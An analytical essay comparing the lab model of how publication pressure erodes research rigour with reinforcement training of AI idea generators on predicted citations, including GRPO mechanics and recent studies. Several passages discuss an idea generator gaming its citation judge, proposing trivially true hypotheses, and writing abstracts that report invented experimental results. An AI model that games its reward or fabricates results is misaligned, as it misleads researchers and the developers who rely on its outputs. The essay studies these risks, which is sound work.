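# Cultural selection of laboratories and gradient training of AI idea generators: how far the comparison holds

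## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) proposed that careless research methods spread when publications decide who gets jobs, funding and students, even if every researcher is honest. They checked the logic with a simulation, the lab model, in which labs that publish more pass their methods on to new labs. Over many generations, the simulated labs took less and less care, and more of what they published was false.

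AI developers now use similar signals of success to train idea generators, AI systems (usually language models) that propose research ideas or hypotheses. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained one to propose computer science ideas that a second model predicts will be highly cited. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) did much the same with a judge trained on citation counts. If rewarding publications degrades the methods of labs, will rewarding an AI system for publishable ideas do the same, by the same route and at the same pace?

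Several recent authors have assumed that the answer is at least partly yes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, cite the lab model and argue that automation lets researchers adapt faster to whatever gets papers accepted. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, points out that the automated reviewer in an AI research pipeline picks the hypotheses for the next round, and calls this a selection pressure. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that AI agents can produce publishable claims faster than scientists can verify them. These arguments are reasons for concern, but they don't measure what happens to a single idea generator during training. Liu and colleagues analyse a mathematical game between authors and reviewers, using illustrative inputs, and Chauhan describes the key figures as first-order estimates.

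The route also matters in practice, because it affects how each system can be fixed. A reform aimed at labs has to change which methods young researchers learn and which labs get to train them, which requires many universities and funders to agree. A company that trains an idea generator can change the reward in an afternoon. If the two processes only look alike, a remedy that fails for labs might work for the AI system, or vice versa.

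### True and false hypotheses: a small case

Suppose a lab tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. The base rate is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, here 10 percent. Each test gives either a positive result, which supports the hypothesis, or a negative one. A method's power is the probability of a positive result when the hypothesis is true, and its false-positive rate is the probability of a positive result when the hypothesis is false.

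Smaldino and McElreath give their careful labs a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. Such a lab correctly supports 80 of the 100 true hypotheses and wrongly supports 45 of the 900 false ones. Of its 125 positive results, 36 percent are false. This share, the false discovery rate, is far above the 5 percent false-positive rate because false hypotheses outnumber true ones nine to one.

If the lab works less carefully, so that its false-positive rate rises to 0.2 while power stays the same, it still gets 80 true findings but now gets 180 false ones too. That makes 260 positive results, more than twice as many as before, and 69 percent of them are wrong. Careless work is also faster. At the speeds Smaldino and McElreath assign to the two kinds of lab, the careless lab completes about 22 percent more studies in the same time, so it gets roughly 318 positive results to the careful lab's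 125. It also makes more true discoveries, about 98 compared with 80, but readers of its papers can't tell which ones they are.

The base rate matters as much as the method. If 500 of the 1,000 hypotheses had been true, the same careless lab would have produced 400 true findings and 100 false ones, a false discovery rate of only 20 percent. The lab model keeps the base rate fixed and lets the methods vary. An idea generator, however, chooses which hypotheses to propose, and somebody else usually tests them. Its ideas could therefore get worse in ways that a lab's methods cannot. For instance, a system rewarded for positive results might learn to propose hypotheses that everyone already knows are true, which would raise the base rate without adding to knowledge.

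These extra positive results help a lab only if positive results are easier to publish than negative ones, and there is good evidence that they are. *An Excess of Positive Results* compares ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, a format in which the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the Registered Reports. The two groups may differ in other ways, so selective publication and inflated false positives may not explain the whole gap.

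An experiment avoids that difficulty. In *The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra 2023), about 500 economists judged short accounts of studies. The accounts differed only in the main finding, which was randomly set to either a large effect or one close to zero, with the same precision. The economists rated the studies with null results 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published, and journal editors showed a similar penalty. The experiment measured beliefs about publication rather than editors' decisions, but such beliefs can be enough to keep researchers from submitting a result. Much of the filtering happens before an editor sees anything. In a survey of 11,069 researchers for Springer Nature's white paper *The state of null results*, only 30 percent of those who had obtained null results had ever submitted them to a journal.

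### How research habits can evolve

An advantage in publishing changes a whole field only if the habits of the successful spread. Lewontin (1970), in *The units of selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. None of these conditions involves genes, so habits can meet them too. In cultural selection, a population's practices change because people copy or pass on some of them more often than others. Lewens (2024), in *Cultural Selection*, describes it as a mechanism similar to natural selection that works when learned items pass from demonstrators to observers.

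Research habits vary between labs. One lab stops collecting data as soon as a result looks significant, while another fixes the sample size in advance. These differences matter because publications weigh heavily in hiring. Smaldino and McElreath cite figures showing that evolutionary biologists newly recruited by the CNRS, the French national research organisation, had 22 publications on average in 2013, up from 12.5 in 2005. Habits also spread, directly when students found their own labs and indirectly when other labs imitate a prestigious one. A student who learned the first lab's stopping rule may teach it to their own students in good faith.

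Inheritance is the hardest of the three conditions to demonstrate in real laboratories. In *Biomedical supervisors' role modeling of open science practices*, Haven, Abunijela and colleagues (2023) examined 211 pairs of supervisors and PhD candidates at Dutch medical centres. Candidates whose supervisors had shared data had 2.2 times the odds of sharing their own, or 4.6 times once the researchers had checked the data-sharing statements by hand. The link was weaker for open-access publishing and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for institution. The study cannot show who influenced whom, and sharing data is not the same as rigour. *Questionable research practices in student final theses* examines behaviour more closely related to rigour. Among German students, the supervisor's attitude, as the student perceived it, was one predictor of whether the student used questionable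 practices, although most students reported using none of those listed.

Successful mentors also tend to have successful students. *A genealogical approach to academic success* argues that mentors with more PhD students pass on their knowledge at a higher rate, which is what differential reproduction means here. *The academic Great Gatsby Curve* shows that former students have become increasingly likely to have a citation rank similar to their mentor's. This is as consistent with students inheriting contacts and a famous name as it is with them inheriting methods. Real labs probably meet all three conditions to some degree, but it remains uncertain how faithfully students reproduce the habits that affect false positives.

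If the conditions hold, the result can arise without anyone planning it. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Smaldino presents this explanation alongside two more familiar ones, incompetence and fraud, and notes that incentives can do harm even when researchers disregard them. A scientist who ignores publication counts and works slowly may keep good habits for a whole career, but will tend to have fewer students to pass them on to.

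### What training does to an idea generator

Given a prompt, such as a request for a study on sleep and memory, a language model assigns a probability to every text it could produce. Each answer is one draw from those probabilities, not the best idea picked from a stored list. Together, the probabilities are the model's policy. The policy depends on the model's parameters, typically billions of numbers, so changing the parameters changes how often each idea comes up.

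Training adjusts a model to raise a number called the reward. For an idea generator, the reward might stand for publication, citation or a positive result. Because citations take years to arrive, developers generally train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the outcome, and use its prediction as the reward.

Gradient training then proceeds in small steps. The idea generator produces several ideas for the same prompt, and the reward model scores them. The training program works out which way to adjust each parameter to make the better-scoring ideas more probable, shifts all the parameters slightly that way, and starts again. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the core of the calculation similarly, as finding the parameters that contribute to an action and making that action more or less likely in future. For example, using made-up figures, a kind of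 idea that had a 2 percent chance of appearing might have a 2.1 percent chance after one step. After thousands of steps, it could make most other kinds of idea rare. The same system continues throughout with slightly changed parameters, whereas in the lab model, labs die and others take their place.

The reward used in training is nearly always a proxy for something else. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes the proxy reward, which training raises, from the ground-truth reward, which the developers care about. The method rests on the hope that raising a good proxy should raise the ground-truth reward too. For research ideas, this can fail in two ways. The reward model may predict citations wrongly, and citations may reflect something other than scientific value. Kale and colleagues themselves call citations a noisy proxy. Publication records have the same weakness. In *LLMs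 learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained AI evaluators to predict the prestige tier of the journal that published a piece of work, but they treat that tier as a proxy for a field's judgement, not as true quality.

### Simulated labs, real labs and the trained system

The simulated labs in the lab model differ from real laboratories in ways that matter for the comparison. Each of the 100 simulated labs is a small set of numbers for its power, its replication rate (how often it repeats published studies to check them) and its effort (the rigour that lowers false positives and slows output). A new lab inherits its parent's numbers, sometimes with a small random change. Real laboratories consist of people who learn from supervisors, textbooks and rivals, and who know a good deal about what search committees look for. The idea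 generator is one system with one set of parameters, trained by a procedure that somebody designed.

The idea generator can therefore differ from the simulation without differing from real labs. For example, Smaldino and McElreath stipulate that their simulated researchers never cheat, to show that decline doesn't require cheating. They are more cautious about real science, where they think it likely that some researchers respond to the incentives while others do their best and get selected anyway. An AI system that learned to tailor its ideas to please its judge would differ greatly from the simulated labs, but perhaps not very much from an ambitious department.

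In one respect, the simulation may describe the AI system better than it describes the labs it was built to model. In the simulation, a single running total of pay-offs decides which labs reproduce, and in training, a single reward decides which ideas become more probable. But real scientific careers have several routes to success, as Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge.

The general claim that is supposed to carry over from laboratories to gradient training is that practice moves toward whatever brings reward. This claim is older than the lab model. The social scientist Donald Campbell argued in 1976 that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in decisions, the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. The movement toward reward carries over almost by definition, since gradient training is designed to raise the reward. Whether this movement does any harm depends on how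 far the reward diverges from the purpose behind it, and the general claim does not establish how quickly that happens or what would prevent it.

The lab model's more specific claims are that decline needs no intent, that it is gradual, and that replication slows it without stopping it. These are the interesting claims, but they are less secure and can change even when the subject is still labs. *The natural selection of good science* (2020) examines a version in which labs can also put effort into choosing better hypotheses. The bad outcome is still possible, but there is a second stable outcome with high effort and few false positives. Over a broad range of settings, more starting points lead to this second outcome than to the bad one. An idea generator's job is to choose hypotheses, so this variant may be at least as relevant as the original.

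Whether the specific claims hold for a trained system depends on five points of comparison: whether there is a population, what passes from one generation or training step to the next, how strongly selection favours success, how widely the process explores, and whether what is being selected can model and game its judge.

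## How does rewarding publications degrade methods in the lab model?

The lab model simulates 100 labs that work in the same field. Each time step has two stages. In the science stage, the labs test hypotheses and publish. In the evolution stage, one lab dies and a new one replaces it. Smaldino and McElreath ran each version of the simulation for up to a million steps and averaged the results of 50 runs.

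Each lab has a power W, an effort e from 1 to 100, and a replication rate r. All labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, so they are identical and fairly careful at first.

### The science stage

At each step, a lab begins a study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 log10(e).

A lab with an effort of 1 therefore begins a study at every step. Each tenfold increase in effort lowers the probability of beginning a study by 0.2, to 0.8 at an effort of 10 and 0.6 at an effort of 100. Smaldino and McElreath consider this decrease fairly mild. They report that their results hold for any formula in which more effort means fewer studies.

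The lab then chooses a hypothesis. With probability r it repeats a published study, and otherwise it tests something new, which has a 10 percent chance of being true. If the hypothesis is true, the lab gets a positive result with probability W. If it is false, the lab still gets a positive result with probability

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

This formula expresses a trade-off between detecting true hypotheses and avoiding false positives. A lab that accepts every hypothesis it tests never misses a true one but also accepts every false one, so when W equals 1, α also equals 1, regardless of effort. When W is less than 1, more effort increases the denominator and so reduces false positives.

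In the lab model, power covers everything a lab does between choosing a hypothesis and announcing a result. This is broader than statistical power, which depends mainly on sample size and effect size. A lab that keeps trying analyses until one gives a positive result can have high power in this sense with very few participants. Effort does not change power (W) in the model, although in practice better data would help a lab detect true effects as well as avoid false ones. Smaldino and McElreath defend this choice with a guess that researchers tend to assume their hypothesis is true and prefer methods that would confirm it.

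Journals in the simulation accept every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. They accept replications whatever the outcome. A lab earns 1 point for a new finding and 0.5 for a replication. If another lab later tries to replicate one of its findings, the original lab gains 0.1 points if the finding holds up and loses 100 if it doesn't. These points add up over the lab's life.

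### The evolution stage

After every lab has had its turn, the program picks ten at random and removes the oldest of them. It then picks ten at random again, and the one with the most points founds a new lab, which inherits its traits. In runs where a trait can evolve, the program has a 1 percent chance of changing it slightly by adding a random number that is equally likely to be positive or negative. For effort, the typical change is about one unit.

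Older labs have had more time to collect points, so they win more of these contests whatever their methods. But all labs age at the same rate, so the long-run difference between them is how quickly they collect points. Without replication, this means how quickly they publish.

The simulated labs don't cheat or plan. Each lab has no information about what earns points or what its rivals are doing, and its three numbers stay fixed from its founding to its death. The random changes to new labs are no more likely to reduce effort than to increase it, so average effort falls only because less careful labs leave more successors. Smaldino and McElreath compare this to the evolution of giraffes, whose necks grew longer because long-necked animals had more offspring, not because individual animals stretched. They expect that if researchers also copied successful rivals on purpose, effort would only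 fall faster.

### What carelessness earns

The advantage of careless labs follows from the two formulas. This calculation uses the starting values and assumes that all studies test new hypotheses. The logarithm of 75 is about 1.875, so a lab begins 0.625 studies per step. Its false-positive rate is 0.8 / (1 + 0.2 × 75) = 0.05. As in the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, 12.5 percent of its studies then give positive results, and 36 percent of these are false. The lab therefore produces 0.125 × 0.625, or about 0.078, publications per step.

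The same calculation for two lower levels of effort gives:

| Effort | Studies per step | False-positive rate | Positive results per study | Publications per step | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.625 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.078 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.765 | 0.20 | 0.260 | 0.199 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.67 | 0.680 | 0.680 | 88% |

An effort of 15 corresponds to the careless lab in that example. (The 2016 paper prints the two efforts as 0.75 and 0.15, but effort cannot go below 1 in the model, and only 75 and 15 produce the false-positive rates that the paper gives.)

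A simulated lab lasts about 100 steps. In that time, a lab with an effort of 75 publishes about eight papers, of which five are right. A lab with an effort of 1 publishes 68, of which eight are right and 60 are wrong.

The careless lab publishes 8.7 times as much as the careful lab, mostly because of its errors. Working faster multiplies its output by 1.6, and getting more positive results per study multiplies it by 5.4.

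This also helps explain why Smaldino and McElreath consider their conclusion robust as long as at least one of two conditions holds: negative results are harder to publish than positive ones, or less effort lets a lab produce more. If journals accepted all results equally, the lab with an effort of 1 would still publish 60 percent more than the lab with an effort of 75, because it completes more studies. If all labs worked at the same speed but journals refused negative results, the lab with an effort of 1 would publish more than five times as much. If neither condition held, effort would not affect the number of publications, and nothing would push effort down. Smaldino and McElreath say they did not test the model systematically over its full range of settings.

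As a field's standards fall, a new lab also gains more by being slightly less careful than the others. Lowering effort from 75 to 74 raises a lab's publications by only about 0.6 percent, but lowering it from 5 to 4 raises them by about 12 percent.

### Letting power, effort and replication evolve

Smaldino and McElreath let the traits evolve in turn, to see what each one does.

Smaldino and McElreath began with power, keeping effort at 75 and leaving out replication. Power rose to 1, and the false-positive rate rose with it, until every study gave a positive result. Ninety percent of published findings are then false, the same share as among the hypotheses tested, so publication is no evidence that a hypothesis is true. They also prove that this must happen if nothing stops it, because the chance of a positive result always increases with power. They call the case unrealistic, since no real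 lab could get away with confirming every hypothesis. Universities and journals can also check some aspects of power, such as sample size.

For this reason, the more important runs hold power at 0.8, as if institutions were enforcing it, and let effort evolve. Effort falls towards its minimum, so false positives and false discoveries rise. False positives are much harder for reviewers to detect than small samples. A field's methods could therefore get worse even if it required high power.

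In the third set of runs, effort and the replication rate could both evolve. Labs started by devoting 1 percent of their studies to replication, roughly the estimated rate in psychology. The conditions were favorable to replication, since journals accepted every replication and a failed one lowered the original lab's score by 100 times what the finding had added. According to the 2016 paper, the replication rate rose slowly to about 8 percent, but effort still collapsed. Smaldino and McElreath then fixed the replication rate at 25 or even 50 percent of all studies. This slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it, because some careless labs always avoided being caught, and those labs had the highest scores.

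### Rebuilding the simulation

The lab model's simulation contained a mistake. For *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023), Florian Kohrt wrote a new program from the published description before looking at the original code. Smaldino and McElreath joined the project later, to discuss the results. The new program reproduced all the main findings but one. In the runs where only power or only effort evolved, the final values differed from the originals by less than 1 percent.

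The exception was the run in which replication evolved. The original program had chosen what each lab studied using the lab's initial replication rate instead of the rate it had inherited. The inherited rate could therefore change across generations without affecting what labs did or earned. It drifted upwards only because it had started close to zero and could not become negative. The 2016 paper had plausibly but wrongly attributed the rise to weak selection for replication.

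When Kohrt and colleagues corrected the error, the replication rate changed much more. It climbed to almost 100 percent after about 730,000 steps and then fell again.

At the starting level of effort, a study of a new hypothesis has a 12.5 percent chance of producing a publication worth 1 point, so it earns 0.125 points on average. A replication always produces a publication and earns 0.5 points. Leaving aside later bonuses and penalties, replication earns more until effort falls below about 4, when more than half of new studies give positive results. After that, careless new research earns more and replication declines.

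Effort still fell to the same low level, so the original conclusion stands, but the early part of the decline has a different cause. Kohrt and colleagues found that the replications themselves made effort fall at first. Journals in the model publish a replication whatever its result and without checking its quality, so labs that mostly replicated gained nothing from the extra time that rigor takes, and their replications became careless.

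They also confirmed that the printed effort values of 0.75 and 0.15 were typing errors, and found a smaller discrepancy that they consider unimportant. In the original code, a lab could reproduce just before it died, whereas in the description the death comes first. Earlier work had used a rather different rule, in which a lab's chance of reproducing was proportional to its pay-off, and had reached similar results.

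### When labs can look for better hypotheses

The labs in the original model draw hypotheses blindly, each with the same 10 percent chance of being true. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin let labs improve these odds by working on theory, which includes reading the earlier literature and building models to rule out implausible ideas. In their version, the probability that a lab's hypothesis is true is

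P(T) = (b₀ + b₁(e − 1)) / e.

A lab with the minimum effort of 1 gets the poorer odds, b₀, and a lab with very high effort approaches the better odds, b₁. In the main simulations, b₀ is 1 percent and b₁ is 25 percent. An effort of 2 raises the share of true hypotheses to 13 percent, and an effort of 10 raises it to about 23 percent.

They compared three situations, each with 100 labs and 1,000 runs. When 1 percent of hypotheses were true regardless of what a lab did, effort fell to its minimum. The same happened when 25 percent were true and labs did not have to work for them. But when labs had to work to raise the share of true hypotheses from 1 percent towards 25 percent, effort rose and stayed high, and false positives fell almost to the lowest rate the methods allowed. Better hypotheses therefore protected good practice only when labs had to work for them.

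This happens because effort now helps a lab produce publishable results. In the original model, a lab that relaxes its standards works faster and gets more false positives, and it loses nothing. In the new version, a lab that relaxes a little also tests fewer true hypotheses. If it is still rigorous enough to reject most of the false ones, it gets fewer positive results overall. The pressure to publish then favours careful labs, although a false positive is still as easy to publish as a true one and earns the same pay-off.

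The result also needs a second assumption besides theory. Stewart and Plotkin replaced the formula for false positives with one that sets a minimum rate, 4 percent in the main simulations, which a careful lab can approach even at maximum power. When they went back to the original error formulas and kept the choice of hypotheses, bad science evolved again. Power rose to 1, where the original formula makes every false hypothesis look true regardless of effort.

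Holding power at 0.8 would not have kept methods from degrading either, because labs would still have published more at every stage by reducing effort. With the original error formula and the share of true hypotheses rising from 1 to 25 percent, a lab publishes about 0.15 papers per step at an effort of 75, 0.26 at 15 and 0.67 at 1.

The outcome depends on how the false-positive rate changes with effort. In the original formula, false positives increase steadily as effort falls, so each small relaxation brings extra publications. In the replacement, at maximum power and with the 4 percent floor, raising effort from 1 to 2 cuts the false-positive rate from 100 percent to about 8 percent, and further effort changes it little. Labs with moderate or high effort therefore gain few false positives by relaxing slightly, and the benefit of better hypotheses outweighs that gain. Stewart and Plotkin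 have a good reason for changing the formula, since it is hard to think of a science in which no amount of care could prevent false positives. But neither formula comes from measurements of real labs. Without replication, their good outcome also requires a floor no higher than about 8 percent when the best hypotheses have a 25 percent chance of being true.

Because the bad outcome is also stable, the result depends on where the labs start and how much they can change at once. With the original formula for speed, and assuming that labs detect every true hypothesis, a lab near the good outcome publishes about 0.21 papers per step. A lab that makes the minimum effort and confirms everything publishes one paper per step, almost five times as many. The careful labs persist only because new labs differ slightly from their parents, and a lab that reduces its effort slightly does worse. A lab that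 could switch directly to minimum effort and confirming everything would outcompete them. Stewart and Plotkin accept that careless publication of every hypothesis is probably a stable outcome in all fields.

They also found that replication alone did not restore good practice, which agrees with the original model. Combined with theory, replication could sustain careful work in fields whose methods or hypotheses were otherwise not quite good enough to sustain it.

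### Has psychology followed the model?

Both models show what can follow from their assumptions, but real labs might not behave like either. For evidence, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in social and behavioural science papers published between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times out of four. A small effect here is a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, which is common in social science. Power showed no upward or downward trend across the reviews, despite decades of well-known papers urging researchers to use larger samples.

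This agrees with the claim that advice alone does not change methods when careers depend on publications, but it isn't strong evidence for the evolutionary process. The lab model predicts decline, while the reviews show no change. Methods might have deteriorated before 1960 and remained poor, or they might always have been poor, for reasons unrelated to which labs had successors. Statistical power also differs from power in the model, where the harmful change is in effort. Smaldino and McElreath describe the evidence as insufficient, and they built the simulation to check the logic instead.

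A later, larger study found a similar pattern for much of this period. Schneck (2023), in *Are most published research findings false?*, extracted almost 488,000 test results from 35,515 psychology papers published between 1975 and 2017. Statistical power had increased only slightly. If half of the tested hypotheses were true, about 17.7 percent of the significant results would be false. This estimate depends on untestable assumptions, including some about how researchers obtain p-values just below the significance threshold.

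For a rough comparison, if half of all hypotheses are true, as before, the lab model's false discovery rate is about 6 percent at an effort of 75, 20 percent at 15 and 45 percent at 1. Schneck's estimate would put psychology near the middle figure, well short of the model's end point. Psychology may not have had enough time to reach that point, or something may have been holding it back.

Samples in psychology have grown considerably since the early 2010s, when many well-known findings failed to replicate. *Increasing Sample Sizes in Psychology over Time*, a preregistered analysis of 3,176 studies in six journals, reports a median sample of 40 in 1995, 56.5 in 2006 and 122.5 in 2019. In social psychology, the median was between 80 and 100 participants in the decade to 2014 and has since risen to about 250, according to Paul Bogdan's article for the Association for Psychological Science, *How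 Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*. The size of the increase depends on how researchers measure it. In *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology*, the median sample roughly doubled in both fields in a hand-coded set of papers but rose more modestly in a second dataset.

Even with these gains, most studies have little chance of detecting small effects. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, a total sample of 40 has about a 10 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and a sample of 122 has about a 20 percent chance. To reach 80 percent, the usual target, a study needs nearly 800 participants. For a medium effect of 0.5 standard deviations, the same increase in sample size raises the chance of detection from about a third to almost 80 percent.

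*The Power of Science* (Wang, Bartoš and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast. Across about 748,000 estimates from five disciplines, median power for medium effects was above 80 percent in psychology, economics and political science, but well below that in medicine and environmental science. For small effects, published research had too little power in every discipline.

Results have also become stronger. In *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (2025), Bogdan examined 240,355 psychology articles published from 2004 to 2024 and measured the share of significant results with p values between 0.01 and 0.05. A p value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Results in this range fall only narrowly below the usual cutoff of 0.05 and tend to replicate less well. Their share fell from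 32 percent before the crisis to nearly 26 percent in 2024, about what would be expected from studies with 80 percent power. Every branch of psychology improved.

Researchers can get larger samples without taking more care by switching to methods that take less effort, and in social psychology they partly did. Sassenberg and Ditrich compared articles from 2009 and 2011 with articles from 2016 and 2018. *Social Psychology Research Today Has More Participants, Online Studies, Self-Report Measures*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the larger samples went together with more online data collection and more self-report questionnaires. A questionnaire can be the right tool, but if journals insist on large samples while careers still depend on the number of papers, researchers are likely to save effort somewhere else. The lab model makes a similar prediction for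 labs whose power is fixed from outside.

There is less evidence about whether findings now replicate more often. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports new attempts to replicate findings from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. About 49 percent of the papers replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction, and the typical effect was less than half its original size. The year of publication made no significant difference. But the sample ends in 2018, soon after many of the reforms began, and 164 papers spread over ten years could easily be too few to detect a moderate trend. We would need a similar project on papers from the 2020s to learn whether the larger samples and stronger p values have made findings more reliable.

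Psychology has probably improved since about 2012 in some of the ways that can be measured. This doesn't refute the lab model, because Smaldino and McElreath predicted decline only where nothing works against the pressure to publish. In psychology, changes in what journals would accept evidently did work against it. Journals with stronger open-science policies publish studies with larger samples. *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices in Psychological Research* found that 30 percent of articles from 2020 and 2021 reported a power analysis, a calculation of how large a sample the study needs, compared with 10 percent in 2015 and 2016. Several of the journals had begun to require authors to justify their sample sizes.

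The rewards have partly changed too. According to Bogdan, articles with strong p values now receive more citations and appear more often in leading journals, which used to publish weaker results than other journals. The same change doesn't seem to have happened at universities. Researchers at the highest-ranked ones still tend to publish the weakest p values, although Bogdan attributes about two-thirds of this link to their preference for laborious and subtle topics. Universities matter more for the lab model because they decide who trains the next generation.

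The speed of the improvement also suggests that real labs can change their methods, whereas a careless lab in the simulation stays careless until it dies. Samples grew substantially within about ten years, while many of the same people were still running psychology labs. They must have changed their own methods in response to criticism, new journal rules or the example of colleagues.

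## How is an idea generator trained on citations or positive results?

Tong et al. and Kale et al. both trained their idea generators on predicted citations with the same basic rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which determines how each set of scores changes the parameters. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a language model for mathematics problems, introduced GRPO. The previous standard method needed a second model, about as large as the one being trained, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead uses the average score of several answers to the same prompt.

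### Scoring a group of ideas

For each prompt, the generator writes a group of ideas. Kale and colleagues used groups of four and Tong and colleagues groups of eight, while the mathematics model wrote 64 answers per question. The reward model scores every idea. The training program then subtracts the group's average score from each one and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread. The result is the idea's advantage:

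Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of idea i, and r stands for all the rewards in the group.

Kale and colleagues' scale makes a convenient example. Their reward model sorts ideas into five classes of predicted citations, worth 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5 points. Suppose the generator proposes four ways to detect forged photographs, with these made-up results:

| Idea | Predicted citations | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
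|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very high | 5.00 | 2.50 | 1.26 |
| B | High | 3.75 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| C | Low | 1.25 | −1.25 | −0.63 |
| D | Very low | 0.00 | −2.50 | −1.26 |

The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.98. The program adjusts the parameters to make A and B more probable and C and D less probable, with the strongest push on A and D. It applies an idea's advantage to every word of its text, so a stock phrase that happens to appear in successful ideas also becomes more probable.

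An idea's advantage depends on its rivals' scores as well as its own. Suppose another prompt produces three ideas in the low class and one in the medium class. The medium idea earns only 2.5 points, but its advantage is 1.73, higher than idea A's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes this effect to the division by the standard deviation, which enlarges the advantages when nearly all answers to a prompt succeed or nearly all fail. If all four ideas land in the same class, their advantages are all zero, so the scores don't favor any of them.

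The full quantity that training tries to raise, averaged over prompts, is

J = (1/G) Σᵢ min[ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

G is the number of ideas in the group. The ratio ρᵢ is idea i's current probability divided by its probability when the generator wrote it. The clip function limits how much one round of scores can change the generator. With ε at 0.2, there is no further gain from making an above-average idea more probable once its probability has risen by 20 percent, or from making a below-average idea less probable once its probability has fallen by 20 percent.

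The last term penalises distance from the starting model. D_KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far the generator's policy π has moved from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before this training began. It is zero if the two policies are the same. The weight β sets how strongly the divergence is penalised. It was 0.04 for the mathematics model, 0.01 for Kale and colleagues' generator and 0.001 for Tong and colleagues', so the idea generators were penalised less for the same divergence.

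### A tournament judged on citations

Tong and colleagues needed a reward model that could compare ideas, so they started with 2.1 million preprints published up to the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and period, and labelled the more cited paper in each pair as the better one. That paper had to lead by at least eight citations and by at least 30 percent of its own total. This gave them 720,341 pairs, 83 percent of them from physics.

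They then used GRPO to train a language model as a judge. It received the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, reasoned about them and named the one with more citations, earning 1 point if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The larger version of the judge reached an accuracy of 82.7 percent on 1,000 new pairs. The smaller version, which later served as the reward model, reached 77.3 percent, up from 58.1 percent before training. An answer counted only if the judge was right with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25 percent rather than 50. But the test pairs were fairly easy, because the winner always had at least twice as many citations as the loser and at least 32 more.

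When Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same computer scientist, the trained judges still beat their untrained versions, so they had learned more than which authors are famous. The smaller judge was trained only on citations, but it also identified the better-reviewed of two submissions to a machine-learning conference with 79.4 percent accuracy. On biology preprints, its accuracy was 56.3 percent, only about three points higher than before training.

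To train the generator, Tong and colleagues gave it the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and asked for a follow-up idea, also written as a title and abstract. It produced eight ideas for each paper. The smaller judge compared every pair of ideas, 28 in all, and each idea's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won.

Each contest has one winner and one loser, so the average reward in a tournament is always one half, even if all eight ideas improve. The reward therefore cannot be used to tell whether the generator is getting better. If the judge ranks the eight ideas consistently, the best one gets an advantage of about 1.5 whether it is far ahead of the second or barely ahead.

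Tong and colleagues compared each trained generator with its starting model on 200 other papers. Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, decided by majority vote which idea was better. The larger generator won 81.5 percent of comparisons and the smaller one 76.5 percent. The results were almost the same for papers published after the training period.

The evaluators, like the reward model, predicted which of two papers would be cited more. Tong and colleagues justify using them by showing that their majority vote picks the more cited paper in 84.4 percent of benchmark pairs. But people wrote and published those papers, and the evaluators may be less accurate on ideas from a system trained to score highly with a similar judge.

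Citation data seem to explain only part of the improvement. Tong and colleagues also trained a generator with an ordinary language model as the judge. This judge had not been trained on their citation pairs, but the larger generator still beat its starting model 73.0 percent of the time. So most of its lead over an even split came from training it towards ideas that language models already predict will be cited. Training the judge on citation pairs added 8.5 percentage points, or 12.5 on the later papers.

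Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the proposed studies, yet some of the sample abstracts describe successful experiments. One abstract from the trained generator describes a new way to train reasoning models and reports that it recovered more correct answers in mathematics and programming tests. Training did not create this problem, because the starting model's abstracts also contain invented results. The problem probably comes partly from the instruction to write an abstract like that of a typical academic paper. But the judge was trained on abstracts of finished studies and cannot tell real results from invented ones.

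### Predicting citations for a given goal

Kale and colleagues tried to remove some of these cues. They argue that a judge comparing papers with different aims can pick winners by how popular the topic is or how impressive the results sound. They used a language model to extract the research goal and a description of the idea, without the findings, from each of about 100,000 computer science papers. The reward model takes both as input and predicts how well an idea for that goal will do.

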